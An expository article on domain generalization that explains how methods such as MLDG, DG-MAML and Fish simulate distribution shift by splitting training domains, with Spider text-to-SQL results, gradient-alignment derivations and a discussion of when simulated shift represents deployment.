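# Simulating distribution shift by splitting training domains, and when the simulated shift represents deployment

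## Learning from several domains to predict on an unseen one

In machine learning, domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it performs well on a source it was not trained on. For example, a company might train a diagnostic classifier on scans from five hospitals and install it in a sixth. Researchers call each source a domain, a group of examples that share a data distribution. A model that is highly accurate on its training domains is often less accurate on a new one.

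Some methods try to prepare a model for an unseen domain by simulating the shift during training. At each step, the algorithm divides the training domains into two groups and favours updates computed on one group that also reduce error on the other. This makes sense only if the differences among the training domains resemble the difference between those domains and the one where the model is deployed. Whether they do is a separate question from whether the methods beat ordinary training on the same data.

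### A parser meets a new database

Text-to-SQL parsing translates questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Wang, Lapata and Titov (2020), in *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, illustrate the difficulty of handling an unseen database with a parser that trains on questions about a database of concerts and singers and must then write queries for one about farms. Suppose a user asks for the statuses of the cities in the farm database and the average population for each status. The correct query selects the column Status and the average of Population from the table City, grouped by Status. The parser receives the schema (the list of tables and columns) with the question, so its input contains the right names. But it has to connect the word "statuses" to a column that may never have occurred in training, and other questions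 give weaker hints.

In this example each database is a domain. The concert database is a training domain, for which the parser has questions paired with correct queries, and the farm database is the deployment domain. If $x$ is the input (a question with its schema) and $y$ is the correct query, a domain is a joint distribution $P(x,y)$. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and deployment distributions. The inputs can change, and so can the relation between input and correct query. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) allows for both. With a new database, most of the visible change is in the inputs, which have new table names, columns and vocabulary. The relation can change as well, because people who ask the same vague question of two databases may expect different columns in reply.

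Ordinary supervised learning relies on the i.i.d. assumption, that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the assumption holds, the average error on a large sample is a good estimate of the error on future examples. The farm database violates the assumption because its questions come from a distribution that supplied no training examples, and adding more questions about concerts would not change that.

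### Spider, and the cost of an unseen database

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, built a benchmark for this situation. Most earlier text-to-SQL datasets used a single database for training and testing, often with the same queries on both sides, so a model could score well by memorizing query templates. Spider has 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries on 200 databases, in 138 subject areas such as colleges, clubs and television shows. (Yu and colleagues use the word "domain" for the subject areas. Wang and colleagues use it for the individual databases, which is the more useful unit when the question is how a parser copes with a new schema.)

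For training, Yu and colleagues added 1,659 questions from six older datasets, which brings the total to 11,840 questions on 206 databases. They put each database in only one set, with 146 databases (8,659 questions) for training, 20 (1,034 questions) for development, and 40 (2,147 questions) for the final test. They kept the test questions private, which is why many published comparisons use the development set. The usual metric, exact set match, splits the predicted and reference queries into clauses and counts a prediction as correct only if the contents of every clause match, in any order. It ignores constants such as a particular name or year.

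To measure how much unfamiliar databases lowered performance, Yu and colleagues also split the data at random by question, so that questions about the same database could appear in both the training and test sets. All five of their models did worse when the test databases were new. TypeSQL, the best on the random split, dropped from 33.0% to 8.2%, while SQLNet dropped only from 18.3% to 12.4%. A developer who chose between the two by their scores on familiar databases would have picked the worse parser for new ones.

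Those parsers were weak by later standards. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a much stronger one, their own reimplementation of RAT-SQL, then the leading design on Spider. They trained it on 80% of the question-query pairs from each database in the training and development sets (7,702 examples) and tested it on the other 20% (1,991 examples). It scored 78.2% on these familiar databases. When they trained it on Spider's standard training set and tested it on the 20 unseen development databases, it scored 56.4%, which is 21.8 percentage points lower, even though it had almost a thousand more training examples. (Their introduction gives the gap as "more than 25%", which fits only as a proportion of the higher score.) The 56.4% is for the model that did best on that same development set; the average over three runs was 55.6%.

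Wang and colleagues warn that this comparison is only a proxy for the effect of domain shift, because the two figures come from different test questions. If the questions about the 20 development databases happen to be harder, that explains part of the gap. Paraphrases are also a problem. Spider contains about 1.8 questions for every distinct query, partly because reviewers added reworded versions of some questions. Dividing the data by question can put one wording in training and another in the test set, so that the parser only has to reproduce a query from its training data. Yu and colleagues criticize older datasets for this, but the criticism also applies to some extent to any division of Spider by question. The overlap would inflate the 78.2%, so the 21.8-point gap may well overstate the effect of the new databases alone. It is hard to dispute that new databases reduce accuracy, since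 all six parsers tested by two research groups did worse on them.

The absolute scores are out of date. HyperAI's *Text To Sql On Spider*, a public list of results, shows 75.5% on the development set for a later parser built on the language model T5-3B. Scores from different years are not strictly comparable, because the maintainers revised about 4% of the development examples in June 2020, according to the change log in the *Spider* code repository (2018). Comparing the 78.2% with the 56.4% is useful because both scores come from the same parser design and research group.

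### What the learner may see of the new domain

Domain generalization has two close relatives, and the difference lies mostly in what data from the deployment domain the learner gets.

In domain adaptation, the learner gets some data from the deployment domain, also called the target domain. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, describe the usual case as labelled data from the source domain plus either unlabelled data or a small amount of labelled data from the target domain. For the farm database, the target data could be a log of real user questions without the correct queries, which engineers use to adjust the parser before release. The drawback is that they must repeat this work for each new domain. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, give a medical example in which every patient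 is a domain, so a laboratory that relied on adaptation would have to adapt its classifier for each new patient. In domain generalization, the learner sees no data from the deployment domain during training, and the model is used there without retraining.

Few-shot meta-learning aims to make models learn quickly after deployment. The best-known algorithm is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It searches for starting parameters from which a few training steps, on a few labelled examples, produce a good model for a new task. A user of the farm database would write a handful of correct queries, and the parser would train on them before answering anything else. Much of the work on simulated shift borrows its methods from MAML, so it is easily confused with few-shot meta-learning. In *Learning to Generalize*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) explain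 that domain generalization has no target examples for fine-tuning, so the training objective has to reward good performance without that step.

Few-shot meta-learning also differs in what changes. It typically gives the model a new task and new labels, whereas domain generalization usually keeps the task and labels and changes the data (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey). Text-to-SQL fits this description of domain generalization a little awkwardly, because a correct answer for the farm database can contain column names that no training answer contained. The task stays the same only in the sense that the parser always chooses names from the schema supplied with the question.

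In symbols, there are $K$ training domains with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$, and domain $k$ supplies $n_k$ labelled examples. A model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ will face a deployment distribution $P_{\text{dep}}$ that differs from all of them. The aim is to make

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{dep}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

small, where $\ell$ is the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Nothing in this statement connects $P_{\text{dep}}$ with $P_1,\dots,P_K$. Without some connection the problem is hopeless, because excellent results on the training domains would be compatible with any result at all on the new one. Blanchard and colleagues supply a connection by assuming that all the domains, including the new one, are draws from a single distribution over domains. Every other method needs an assumption that does the same job, whether or not its inventors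 write it down.

### Pooled training

The simplest thing to do with several training domains is to ignore the boundaries between them. Pooled training puts all $N=n_1+\dots+n_K$ examples together and looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss:

$$L_{\text{pool}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j^{(k)}),\,y_j^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $(x_j^{(k)},y_j^{(k)})$ is the $j$-th example from domain $k$. Many papers call this procedure empirical risk minimization, or ERM. For a parser, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct query. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

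The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is the list of rates at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. For the parser that scored 56.4%, this list has about 10 million entries, one per parameter. Training lowers the loss by taking repeated small steps against the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch from the pool instead of all $N$ examples, and on Spider such a batch usually mixes questions about many databases.

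There is a second way to take the average, which is to average within each domain first and then across domains:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j^{(k)}),\,y_j^{(k)}\big)$$

Li and colleagues write their training loss in this form. The two versions are equal when all domains have the same number of examples, but Spider's domains differ in size. The six older datasets supply 1,659 of the 8,659 training questions, so they have 19% of the weight in the first formula but 4% in the second, where they count as six databases out of 146. If a new method uses one weighting and its baseline uses the other, the comparison mixes the effects of the method and the weighting.

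Pooled training ignores which domain each example came from. Li and colleagues, who were proposing an alternative to it, concede that it can be very effective and can outperform many methods designed for domain generalization. A parser that has to do well on 146 databases at once, for example, gains little from learning patterns that work on only one of them. To show that simulating shifts helped, a method therefore has to beat pooled training on the same data, not just score well on unseen domains.

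### Origins

The formal problem goes back to 2011, when Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied how to label a new sample given several labelled samples from similar distributions, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. They applied their method to flow cytometry, which measures properties of individual blood cells. Each patient is a domain, and the classifier must pick out one type of cell in a patient whose cells no expert has labelled. Their classifier used the new patient's whole unlabelled sample at prediction time, whereas the parsers described above have no such sample to use. Even with this extra data, its error was only slightly lower than that of pooling. Their 2011 poster reports 1.67% for their method and 1.71% for pooling, measured on each of 35 patients in turn after training on the others, though pooling did worse on 26 of the 35. In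 2013 Muandet and colleagues called the problem "domain generalization" and introduced a method for finding features whose distribution varies little between domains. In 2017 Li and colleagues introduced MLDG (Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization), the algorithm that divides the training domains into virtual source and virtual target domains at every step, and tested it on image classification and two simple control problems. In 2020 Wang, Lapata and Titov applied the MLDG objective to text-to-SQL parsing, with databases as the domains, and called the result DG-MAML.

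## How training domains are split and used in a training step

MLDG changes only the training step. The network, data and loss function can stay the same as in pooled training, and the method adds no parameters. Li and colleagues wanted to give more weight to improvements on some training domains if they carried over to others, so their algorithm tries out a step before making the real one.

### One step of MLDG

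One of Li and colleagues' control problems is cart-pole, in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pole has a different length in each domain, and six domains are available for training. A single step goes like this:

1. Pick two of the six domains as virtual targets and keep the other four as virtual sources.
2. Compute the average loss $F(\theta)$ on the virtual sources, and its gradient $F'(\theta)$.
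3. Take a trial step to new parameters, $\theta'=\theta-\alpha F'(\theta)$.
4. Compute the average loss $G(\theta')$ on the virtual targets, using the new parameters.
5. Return to the original $\theta$ and take the real step, which follows the gradient of both losses together:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\big[F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta-\alpha F'(\theta))\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step, $\gamma$ is the size of the real step, and $\beta$ is the weight of the virtual target loss. The next training step uses a new split. Six domains allow 15 splits of this kind, so over a long run every domain is used in both roles many times.

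The algorithm discards $\theta'$ after step 4, but the gradient in step 5 still has to account for how $\theta'$ depends on $\theta$. A slightly different $\theta$ would have led to a different trial step.

The virtual target examples for image classification are already on disk. In cart-pole, the data depend on how the program plays, so it has to generate the examples by playing new games with the parameters $\theta'$ in the two virtual target environments. For images, Li and colleagues used PACS, a benchmark with four styles of picture (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), and set $\alpha=\gamma=0.0005$ and $\beta=1$.

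### DG-MAML: the same step with 146 databases

Wang and colleagues kept this objective, with $\beta=1$, and adapted the sampling to Spider's 146 training databases. At each step, DG-MAML draws a virtual task, which consists of one group of databases used as virtual sources and a separate group used as virtual targets. It then draws 12 questions from each group and computes the two losses on only those questions, so at most 24 databases affect any one step. Training runs for up to 20,000 steps, or 480,000 question draws, which is about 55 per training question.

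The trial step is plain gradient descent with $\alpha=0.0005$. For the real step, Wang and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.0009 and kept the one that worked best on Spider's development databases. Most of their reported scores come from those databases, so they chose $\alpha$ using a little information about domains that were supposed to be unseen.

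### Why there is no fine-tuning on the virtual target

MAML also has a trial step, but it takes that step on a few labelled examples of a task and then measures the loss on other examples of the same task. This imitates how a few-shot model is fine-tuned after deployment. The parser isn't fine-tuned on the real target domain, so Wang and colleagues argue that it shouldn't be fine-tuned on a simulated one either. Both MLDG and DG-MAML take the trial step on virtual source data only.

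The model also learns from the virtual target, because the gradient of $G$ is part of the real step. A few steps later, the same database may be a virtual source. Once training is well under way, the model has already learned from practically every database it meets as a virtual target, so the target is "unseen" only for the length of one trial step. $G(\theta')$ measures whether one more step on some databases helps on others, for a parser that has trained on all of them. This imitates deployment much less closely than training a parser from scratch without certain databases and then testing it on them, which would take a full training run for every split.

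### An earlier design that did fine-tune

A year before DG-MAML, Givoli and Reichart (2019) simulated a shift differently in *Zero-Shot Semantic Parsing for Instructions*. Their parser turned instructions such as "turn off the light in the bedroom on floor 2" into commands for seven small applications, including a calendar, a file manager and a lighting system. They trained on six applications and tested on the seventh. They first trained the parser on one group of the six, then used the resulting parameters as the starting point for training on the rest.

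This procedure doesn't measure how well the parser does on the second group before training on it. The first group can influence the result only by setting the starting point for training on the second. Givoli and Reichart point out that their loss is non-convex, so different starting points lead to different final parameters. If the loss had a single minimum and the second stage ran long enough to reach it, the parser would be the same as one trained on the second group alone.

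They chose the division by holding out each of the six training applications in turn, training on the other five under various divisions, and keeping the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out application. The held-out application was new to the parser, which makes this a cleaner test than a virtual target in MLDG. But this method doesn't scale, because five applications can be divided into a first and a second group in 30 ways, while 146 databases can be divided in about $10^{44}$. Wang and colleagues raise this objection and instead draw a new random division at every step.

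The two-stage parser averaged 44.5% accuracy, against 39.1% for ordinary training with the same features. Its effect on individual weights is more useful here. In an application for managing shipping containers, people often identified things by position, as in "the container in the third terminal". In another, for editing lists of numbers, they mostly used the value, as in "Remove the number 2 from the list". A parser trained on containers and other applications, but not on lists, tended to associate "in" with positions. When used on lists, the parser from ordinary training tended to delete the item at position 2. Two-stage training lowered the weight on the link between "in" and a position by 88.7 percentile ranks, and raised the weight on the sound link between "the first" and a position.

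### What the trial step adds to the objective

MLDG also discourages links of this kind, and a short calculation shows how. For a small change $d$ in the parameters, the target loss changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient with $d$:

$$G(\theta+d)\approx G(\theta)+G'(\theta)\cdot d$$

The trial step is $d=-\alpha F'(\theta)$. Substituting it gives

$$G(\theta-\alpha F'(\theta))\approx G(\theta)-\alpha\,F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta)$$

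and the whole objective becomes

$$F(\theta)+\beta G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta).$$

The first two terms are an ordinary weighted loss on all the training domains, and they are all that remains if $\alpha=0$. At least for small trial steps, MLDG differs from pooled training only through the third term.

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For the two gradients, it is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions and positive when they point in broadly similar ones, so that a step that lowers the source loss also lowers the target loss. Because the dot product has a minus sign in the objective, minimizing the objective favours parameters at which the gradients agree. This agreement is called gradient alignment, and Li and colleagues describe its effect as two losses that fall in a coordinated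 way.

The dot product also grows when the gradients get longer, even if their directions agree no more than before. The first two terms counteract this growth, because long gradients usually mean that the model fits the data poorly. Li and colleagues tried dividing the dot product by both lengths, which leaves only the cosine, but this variant performed worse than the original on PACS. The approximation becomes less accurate as $\alpha$ grows, because it ignores how the target gradient changes along the trial step. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) extends the expansion by one order and treats negative dot products as conflicts that need a separate remedy.

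### A worked example with two features

Suppose a parser has one weight on a feature that helps everywhere, such as a match between a word in the question and a column name. It has a second weight on a feature that helps in the virtual source and hurts in the virtual target, like the link between "in" and a position. At the current parameters the gradients are

$$F'=(-1,-2),\qquad G'=(-1,\,2).$$

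A negative gradient entry means that raising the weight lowers the loss. With $\alpha=0.1$, the trial step adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.2 to the second, so the source loss falls by about $0.1\times1+0.2\times2=0.5$. The change to the first weight lowers the target loss by about 0.1, but the change to the second raises it by about 0.4, so the target loss rises by about 0.3. The dot product of the two gradients is $(-1)(-1)+(-2)(2)=-3$, and multiplying it by $-\alpha$ gives the same increase of 0.3.

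Without the second feature, both gradients are $-1$. Their dot product is 1, and the trial step lowers the target loss by about 0.1. The source loss also falls by only 0.1, so the parser improves less on the source than it would with the second feature, but the improvement carries over to the target.

The example shows what the third term measures, but not how training responds to it. The value $-3$ belongs to the current parameters. To improve it, training has to find other parameters where the dot product is higher. A deep network has plenty of room for this, because the earlier layers compute the features and can change until the second one hardly matters. A model with fixed features has much less room, and sometimes none. For instance, these two losses have exactly the gradients above when both weights are zero:

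$$F=\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-2)^2,\qquad G=\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(w_2+2)^2$$

Pooled training on the two domains ends at $w=(1,0)$, which uses the good feature and ignores the bad one. The second weight ends at zero because the two domains' gradients for it cancel. MLDG also ends at $(1,0)$ if the domains swap roles half of the time.

### When splitting changes nothing

That result is an instance of a more general pattern, which is easiest to see with one parameter. Let domain $i$ have loss $(\theta-m_i)^2/2$, which is minimized at $\theta=m_i$. Pooled training with equal weights converges to the mean $\bar m$ of the $m_i$.

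For a given split, let $m_S$ be the mean over the virtual sources and $m_T$ the mean over the virtual targets. The source gradient is $\theta-m_S$, so the trial step leads to $\theta'=(1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha m_S$. The gradient of the full MLDG objective is then

$$(\theta-m_S)+\beta(1-\alpha)\big[(1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha m_S-m_T\big].$$

Now let the splits be symmetric, with groups of fixed size and every domain equally likely to be a target. Averaged over all splits, $m_S$ and $m_T$ both equal $\bar m$, and the gradient simplifies to

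$$\big[1+\beta(1-\alpha)^2\big](\theta-\bar m).$$

This expression is zero only at $\theta=\bar m$ for any positive $\beta$. If three domains have their best parameters at 0, 1 and 5, pooled training and MLDG both converge to 2, whatever the trial step size. The derivation uses no approximation, so the trial steps and virtual targets only make training slower here.

The outcome changes if the losses also differ in curvature, meaning how sharply they rise on either side of the minimum. Suppose two domains have losses $\theta^2/2$ and $3(\theta-1)^2/2$. Pooled training settles at 0.75, closer to the second domain's minimum because that domain's loss rises more sharply. MLDG with $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=1$ and alternating roles settles at about 0.79. It goes further because the alignment term pushes $\theta$ away from the midpoint, 0.5, where the dot product of the two gradients, $3\theta(\theta-1)$,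 is lowest. The pooled solution is already on the second domain's side of the midpoint, so the push moves it further towards that domain. When the curvatures are equal, the pooled solution is the midpoint itself, and the alignment term does not favour either side.

With quadratic losses and symmetric splits, splitting changes the solution only when the domains' losses differ in curvature. (Non-quadratic losses can have different curvature at the same $\theta$ even if one is a shifted copy of the other, so splitting may matter for them too.) In linear regression, the curvature depends only on the inputs. If several hospitals have patients with the same distribution of measurements, but the best regression coefficients differ between hospitals, MLDG with linear regression gives the same answer as pooling. It can give a different answer if the distribution of measurements also differs. Whether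 that answer is better depends on the deployment domain. Moving from 0.75 to 0.79 helps if the deployment optimum is at 1 and hurts if it is at 0.6.

Large networks can often fit all their training domains almost perfectly. If the gradient is zero on every training domain, neither the trial step nor the alignment term changes the parameters. Such a network usually has many perfect fits, and MLDG can affect only which of them training reaches, by changing the path it takes.

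### The cost of second derivatives

The exact gradient of the MLDG objective is

$$F'(\theta)+\beta\,\big(I-\alpha H_F(\theta)\big)\,G'(\theta'),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_F$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the source loss. For Wang and colleagues' parser, with about 10 million parameters, the table would have $10^{14}$ entries. Nobody writes it out. Software computes the product of $H_F$ and $G'$ directly by differentiating back through the trial step, but this still takes time and memory. The basic parser trained in 10 hours, and with DG-MAML it took 24. For versions built on the pretrained language model BERT, the times were 36 and 68 hours.

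Training can also become less stable. Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-supervised Meta-learning with Disentanglement for Domain-generalised Medical Image Segmentation*, used the same split and trial step to train a network that outlines parts of the heart and spinal cord in scans from several clinical centres. They report that the virtual target part of the step is unstable to train, which they attribute to the second-order gradients. When they added two loss terms to that part, training sometimes collapsed, so they left both out.

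One shortcut is to ignore the trial step's dependence on $\theta$. This removes $H_F$ and leaves a sum of two ordinary gradients, $F'(\theta)+\beta G'(\theta')$. Wang and colleagues' version, DG-FMAML (again with $\beta=1$), took 13 hours, or 42 with BERT. It was less accurate than DG-MAML on average but more accurate than ordinary training.

It may seem odd that the shortcut works at all, since alignment comes from the very dependence that it ignores. The explanation is that the target gradient is still computed at the trial parameters:

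$$G'(\theta')\approx G'(\theta)-\alpha H_G(\theta)F'(\theta)$$

Differentiating the alignment term $-\alpha F'\cdot G'$ in full gives two pieces, $-\alpha H_GF'$ and $-\alpha H_FG'$. The shortcut keeps the first piece and loses the second. When the same two groups of domains swap roles on another step, the piece that was missing appears and the other one drops out. On average, with $\beta=1$, the shortcut therefore pushes towards alignment in the same direction as the full method, at half the strength. (Wang and colleagues' appendix prints a plus sign in front of $\alpha$ in this expansion. It should be a minus, since with a plus the update would drive the gradients apart.)

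First-order versions remain in use. Qin, Lee and Tu (2026), in *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization*, use one to train detectors of fake speech. Their training data contain fakes from six speech generators. Each generator's recordings form one domain and a copy with added noise forms another, giving 12 domains, which the algorithm splits at random into virtual sources and virtual targets. Each training step computes one gradient on each group and treats the trial step as a constant. They set $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=0.5$. A random split can put a generator's clean recordings among the sources and its noisy ones among the targets, so part of the simulated shift is only a change in noise.

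### Fish: alignment without virtual targets

If alignment is what matters, an algorithm could optimize it directly, without the two roles. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) does this by subtracting from the pooled loss a constant times the average dot product between the gradients of every pair of training domains. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) groups this method with MLDG because both align gradients. MLDG aligns two groups of domains at a time rather than every pair of domains.

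Minimizing that objective directly again takes second derivatives, so they introduced a first-order algorithm called Fish. It copies the current parameters and updates the copy with one small step on each training domain in turn, in random order. Then it moves the original parameters part of the way towards the copy. With two domains whose gradients are $G_1$ and $G_2$ and whose Hessians are $H_1$ and $H_2$, the copy first moves by $-\alpha G_1$. The second gradient, computed from there, is approximately $G_2-\alpha H_2G_1$. The total movement is

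$$-\alpha(G_1+G_2)+\alpha^2H_2G_1.$$

In the opposite order the last term is $\alpha^2H_1G_2$. The average over both orders is

$$-\alpha(G_1+G_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla(G_1\cdot G_2),$$

which is an ordinary pooled step plus a small push towards a larger dot product. Shi and colleagues prove that, for any number of domains, what remains after subtracting the pooled step points in the direction of increasing alignment as $\alpha$ goes to zero. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) proves a similar result by induction, in which each step in such a chain pairs with every other.

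The chain of steps comes from Reptile, a few-shot learning algorithm that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman published in 2018. Reptile takes successive steps on batches from the same task, which favours agreement within a task, whereas Fish uses a different domain for each step, which favours agreement across domains. The chain of steps saves computation, but the user can no longer directly control how strongly alignment counts. Shi and colleagues built a version that restores this control and found that changing the strength made little difference.

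"Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization" illustrates the idea with a small dataset of four yes-or-no features. The first predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain. The second reaches 97% in one training domain, the third reaches 97% in the other, and both are useless in the test domain. A model trained on the pooled domains relies mostly on the second and third features, and gets 97% on the training domains and 57% on the test domain. A model trained with Fish puts most weight on the first feature and gets 93% on both the training and test domains.

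Their second test uses pictures of squares and ovals. Each training domain has its own pair of colours, one for each shape, so a model can either learn the shapes or memorize the colours. In the test pictures, colour doesn't predict shape. All the methods reached 100% accuracy on the training domains, so they differed only in which way of fitting the training data they learned. With 10 training domains, Fish scored 100% on the test pictures, while pooled training scored 50%, no better than guessing.

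Fish also scored 50% there when its batches came from random groups instead of domains, which shows that its advantage came from the domain labels. The labels mattered much less on real pictures. Random grouping lowered Fish's accuracy from 85.5% to 83.9% on PACS. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four older collections, accuracy was about the same with domain labels (77.6%) as without them (77.7%).

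The theory applies to very small steps, averaged over many orderings and batches. Real training has larger steps and noisy batches, so researchers have to measure whether the gradients become aligned. Shi and colleagues found that alignment on the coloured shapes with 15 domains rose under Fish and stayed flat under pooled training. By contrast, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that on PACS and a set of coloured digits, the direction of the Fish gradient fluctuated a great deal, and the gradients of different domains agreed less than under pooled training.

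A modification by Qin and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. After the usual trial step, their method moves the trial parameters a distance of 0.01 back uphill on the source loss before computing the target gradient. They note that this is equivalent to a trial step of size $\alpha-0.01/\lVert F'\rVert$, which can be negative. With $\alpha=0.001$, it is negative whenever the source gradient is shorter than 10. The trial step then makes the source loss worse, and the alignment term changes sign, so the update pushes the gradients towards disagreement. Yet the modified method had lower error than ordinary first-order MLDG in all eight of their comparisons, though from a single random seed. If the gradients were that short for much of the training, alignment can't explain the improvement. Qin and colleagues suggest instead that their method finds parameters where small changes have little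 effect on the loss.

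## What representative shift means, and how it compares with i.i.d.

In simulating shifts, Wang and colleagues assume that divergences between the virtual source and virtual target domains are "representative" of the differences between the training domains and the actual test domains. They concede that this is still an assumption, but call it "considerably weaker" than the i.i.d. assumption. They present it as an intuition and define neither "divergences" nor "representative", so the strength of the assumption depends on what those two words mean.

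Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, start from almost the same idea, that the shifts in the training data should indicate which shifts are probable later. They make it exact by treating the training and deployment domains as independent draws from one distribution over domains. Weaker assumptions could also make it exact, such as that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, or only that some numerical measure of divergence is equal for the simulated and real shifts. The argument for splitting needs exchangeability, which is a weaker assumption than independent draws but a stronger one than equal divergence.

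### Domains as draws from a meta-distribution

A meta-distribution $\mu$ is a probability distribution whose outcomes are whole domains. The assumption is that

$$P_1,\dots,P_K,P_{\text{dep}}\sim\mu\quad\text{independently},$$

and that the examples within each domain are then independent draws from that domain's distribution. For medical images, Eastwood and colleagues suggest that $\mu$ could describe the candidate hospitals, or the possible changes to one hospital's setup. Sampling has two stages, first a hospital and then patients within it.

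*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* introduced this model for domain generalization in 2011. Blanchard and colleagues credit the idea of a distribution over learning problems to Jonathan Baxter, who called such a distribution an "environment" in 2000. They defend the assumption for blood samples on the grounds that almost every cell type has a known tendency to score high or low on most of the measured attributes, so different patients produce roughly similar data.

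Blanchard and colleagues also give a more general model in which only the complete samples are independent draws. Unlike the two-stage model, it allows examples within a sample to depend on each other in any way, and the size of a sample to be related to its contents. It would suit hospitals whose patients arrive in outbreaks, or a group of hospitals in which the large ones treat sicker people.

Neither model restricts how the domains can differ, as long as the deployment domain comes from the same source of variation. This generality is attractive because, as Eastwood and colleagues argue, assumptions about the type of shift are often hard to justify and impossible to test. The drawback is that $\mu$ is usually unknown and can be hard to define. For example, nobody draws a study's hospitals from a distribution, and a hospital more likely joins because it keeps good records and agreed to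 share them.

### Exchangeable domains

Domains are exchangeable if permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

$$(P_1,\dots,P_K,P_{\text{dep}})\overset{d}{=}(\text{the same }K+1\text{ domains in any other order}).$$

Someone who saw all $K+1$ domains without labels couldn't tell which one was for deployment. Independent draws from a meta-distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable domains can be dependent. For instance, if 160 databases are chosen at random for training from a fixed list of 200, the choices are dependent, because a database in the training set can't also be among the other 40. They are still exchangeable, because every ordering of the list is equally likely.

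In this example only the choice of databases is random, so we don't need to imagine a distribution that produced them. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) also treats the training and test domains as two parts of one fixed family, and warns that a division can be "adversarial", with test domains that are much easier than the training domains. A random division makes this unlikely, though with few domains it can still happen by chance. For Spider, exchangeability can hold at most for the 200 newly built databases, because the six from older datasets were always going to be in the training set.

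*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines exchangeability for data with two levels, such as children in classrooms. Permuting the classrooms, or the children within any one classroom, must leave the joint distribution unchanged. Children from different classrooms are not interchangeable, because classmates may resemble each other more than they resemble other children.

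Exchangeability is enough to justify a simulated shift. Take $n$ training domains as virtual sources and one more, $P_{n+1}$, as the virtual target. Swapping $P_{n+1}$ and $P_{\text{dep}}$ in the full list leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so

$$(P_1,\dots,P_n,P_{n+1})\overset{d}{=}(P_1,\dots,P_n,P_{\text{dep}}).$$

If we train a model from scratch on the $n$ sources, its loss on the virtual target therefore has the same distribution as its loss on the deployment domain. The argument requires neither independence nor knowledge of how the domains differ.

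This equality holds over many repetitions of the whole process, including the choice of domains, so the loss on any one virtual target may not be close to the loss at deployment. It also doesn't strictly apply to MLDG, because the parameters before the trial step already depend on data from the virtual target but not on data from the deployment domain. Swapping the two domains would therefore change the model as well as the test. Exchangeability justifies leave-one-domain-out validation, which trains a new model for each held-out domain, but supports MLDG only by analogy.

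The assumption of independent draws becomes useful when one asks what happens as the number of domains grows. Suppose all the hospitals in a region, including the new one, use the same brand of scanner, and a coin toss decided which brand. The hospitals are exchangeable. However many of them supply data, the data show nothing about the other brand, so the average loss does not converge to the average over both brands. For deployment in the same region this is harmless. (By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable sequence that could go on forever always has this form. The domains are independent draws from a meta-distribution that was itself chosen at random.)

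Exchangeability is sufficient but not necessary. Without it, a method could still choose well if parameters that do better on virtual targets also do better at deployment. But checking this requires data from the deployment domain, whereas choosing domains at random gives a reason to expect exchangeability in advance.

### Why equal divergence is not enough

Taken literally, Wang and colleagues' sentence compares amounts of divergence. A common measure is the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence. Given a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that output 0 or 1, it is the largest difference between two domains in any classifier's average output. It is 0 if every classifier in the class has the same average output on both domains, and 1 if some classifier separates them perfectly.

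*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cites a 2010 result by Ben-David and others that bounds the error on a test domain by the error on the training domain plus a divergence. A small divergence therefore tightens the bound. (The full theorem also has a term for how well any single classifier can do on both domains. Without it, the bound would fail for a test domain with identical inputs and reversed labels.) *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) shows that if all the domains in a family are close to each other under a modified $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, its measure of how hard it is to generalize across the family is only 1.

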